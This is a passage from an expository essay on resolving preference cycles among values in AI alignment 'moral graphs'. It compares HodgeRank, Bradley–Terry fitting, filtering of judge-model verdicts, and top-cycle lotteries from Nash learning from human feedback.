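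Differences between the scores form the ranking part of the judgments, and whatever they can't explain is the circular part.

Say that Tact beats Candour by 3, Comfort beats Tact by 2, and Comfort beats Candour by 2, with equal numbers of judges. The two steps add up to 5, but the direct move is worth only 2. HodgeRank spreads the gap of 3 evenly over the three pairs:

| Move | Margin | Ranking part | Circular part |
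|---|---|---|---|
| Candour to Tact | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tact to Comfort | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Candour to Comfort | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The ranking part gives Candour, Tact and Comfort scores of 0, 2 and 3. The circular part is one unit on each step from Candour to Tact to Comfort and back to Candour. The ranking accounts for 14 of the 17 in the sum of squared margins, or 82%. A search for cycles would find none because the arrows don't form one, but the margins still don't fit a ranking perfectly.

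When Priya, Sam and Lena vote, every move around the loop wins by the same margin, so the ranking part is zero and the three values tie. Adding Bluntness doesn't break the tie, because all three end up the same distance above it, so the trick that works on PageRank fails here.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the circular part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide the circular part into loops among three options and longer loops that can't be found by checking three options at a time. They imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. A moral graph might likewise have no settled order among Candour, Tact and Comfort but general agreement that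 all three are wiser than Bluntness.

HodgeRank has drawbacks. It treats wisdom as an amount, with margins that should add up along a chain. The share of people who accept a transition story may also depend more on the story than on the values. And HodgeRank can fail to put first a value that beats every other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank three options 1, 2, 3 and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, but option 1 has the best average position, and HodgeRank puts it first.

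In a related repair, Xu and colleagues had a language-model judge compare every pair of chatbots, then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts how often it beats the others. This raised the correlation between their ranking and one based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The method treats cycles as noise around a true order, which is reasonable for chatbots scored on hundreds of instructions, but pooling the judgments can hide unstable ones.

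They also found a way to add a newcomer with fewer comparisons. They first compare it with an entry near its estimated level, then use the result to choose the next entry. For a list of 85, this takes 7 comparisons instead of 84. If this method were used to place an AI's new values in a moral graph, the search would rely on the existing order and skip most of the comparisons that could contradict it.

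### Deleting arrows and splitting contexts

Another approach is to delete arrows until no cycle is left. Finding the smallest set to delete is NP-hard, as Jiang and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every large graph, though it may well be manageable for a graph the size of the trial's. The smallest set also isn't always unique. Removing any one arrow breaks a cycle of three, and the choice of arrow determines the winner. Deleting the arrow with the narrowest majority is less arbitrary, but a majority of 51 to 49 can still reflect a real disagreement.

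In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) deleted conflicting verdicts from the training data for a judge model. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of chatbot answers to the same question, seeing each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie, with an arrow in each direction. They then found groups of answers in which the arrows lead from any member to any other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data, and they trained a smaller model on the rest.

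The smaller model became more consistent. On average, 50.5% of answers belonged to a group with non-transitive verdicts, compared with 64.3% when the model was trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the improvement depended on which verdicts were removed. Both percentages are high partly because the measure counts every answer in such a group, and because ties caused by position bias can help create these groups.

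Agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. It may not have had much room to rise, since the human judges agreed with one another only 65.7% of the time. Still, the experiment is much better evidence that filtering makes a judge consistent than that it makes its judgments correct.

Yu and colleagues blame non-transitivity on low-quality training data. If they filtered votes on Candour, Tact and Comfort, each value would have one win, so the method would treat all three as tied and discard every vote in the cycle. A model trained on the remaining votes might then pass a test for cycles because its training data left out the disagreement.

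Splitting the arrows by context keeps all the votes, but enough splitting will remove any cycle, so a proposed split needs its own test. Researchers could look for the split in half of the judges' answers, then check whether it also removes the cycle from the other half. If it doesn't, they have probably just sorted the votes until the cycle disappeared.

### Keeping the whole top cycle

If the cycle reflects a real conflict, a developer could stop looking for a single winner. Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair is tied, any set of options divides in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is a single option or a set whose members form a cycle, and every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one. The highest group is the top cycle. If Candour, Tact and Comfort form a cycle and all three are wiser than Bluntness, they make up the top cycle, and the developer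 can at least rule out Bluntness.

To choose within the top cycle, one can use a lottery. Imagine a game in which two players each pick a value, and a player's chance of winning is the share of people who prefer their value to the other player's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy. If one value beats all the others, both players always pick it. Otherwise, they have to choose at random, with probabilities that no opponent can exploit. Suppose the votes are:

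- Tact beats Candour by 70 to 30.
- Comfort beats Tact by 60 to 40.
- Candour beats Comfort by 55 to 45.

The equilibrium lottery picks Comfort four times in seven, Candour twice and Tact once. Tact has the smallest share despite having the biggest win, because in a cycle of three each value's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the margin between Candour and Comfort is the narrowest. Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery never picks anything outside the top cycle, though in larger cycles it may leave out some members.

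They study this game because of a training method called Nash learning from human feedback, in which two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model to give every response a single score. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. This matters for moral graphs because one training method that Klingefjord and colleagues suggest would train a reward model on values ordered by their position in the graph, and values in a cycle have no such order.

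Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three people each rank the responses at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. For example, three random rankings of three values produce a cycle one time in 18. Eighty-five values can be split into 28 separate groups of three, so the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{28}$, or about 20%. For 300 values it is about 0.3%, even before counting other possible groups of three.

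Real people don't rank responses at random, and they agree on many comparisons. The proof also covers a model in which some responses are more popular than others, but only if their popularity stays within fixed limits. The proof is therefore a warning about what happens with many similar options, not an estimate for a real moral graph. A cycle may also be harmless. In another example, three responses form a loop and a fourth beats all of them. No set of scores matches every pairwise comparison, but scores could still put the fourth response first.

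Liu and colleagues see the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences, which it does when there is a top cycle. But if Tact and Candour are the only options and 60% of people prefer Tact, the equilibrium always picks Tact, even though 40% prefer Candour. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that methods of this kind can't in general reproduce people's preferences in exact proportion, at least if they convert preferences into payoffs smoothly.

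The same work finds that staying inside the top cycle depends on anti-symmetry conditions, which roughly require the model's verdict to reverse when the two options are swapped. Several preference models in current use don't guarantee this. A judge with a position bias violates it, so a lottery based on its verdicts could pick a value that people consider worse than everything in the top cycle.

A lottery is also an odd way to advise someone. The friend with the bad novel might hear comforting words on Monday and a list of its faults on Tuesday, for reasons unrelated to her or the book. A lottery seems better suited to dividing influence fairly among the raters than to helping her.

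### Matching the treatment to the cycle

Since these methods make different assumptions about what a cycle is, a developer should run the tests before choosing one:

| What the tests find | Probable cause | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The loop disappears when judges answer again. | Noise | Collect more answers, then use HodgeRank or the Bradley–Terry model. |
| The loop disappears when everyone considers the same detailed occasion. | A hidden context | Split the arrows by context and check the split on new judges. |
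| The loop remains, but each judge's own answers fit a ranking. | A real conflict | Keep the top cycle and look for a new value, or use a lottery. |
| One judge gives the same loop again on the same occasion. | A standing cycle | Show her all three judgments together and ask which she would give up. |

Using the wrong treatment can do damage. If a developer treats Lena's dissent as noise, her view disappears from the graph even though she answered carefully. If the developer treats tired raters' mistakes as a moral conflict, an AI system may give people random advice on a question everyone agrees about.

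The last row has no algorithm because the loop alone doesn't show which of the three judgments is wrong. A judge who sees them side by side may notice that the story about Comfort never mentioned the truth, and withdraw that judgment. If she still accepts all three, the developer can remove the values she has ruled out from the list and let the person asking for advice choose among the rest.
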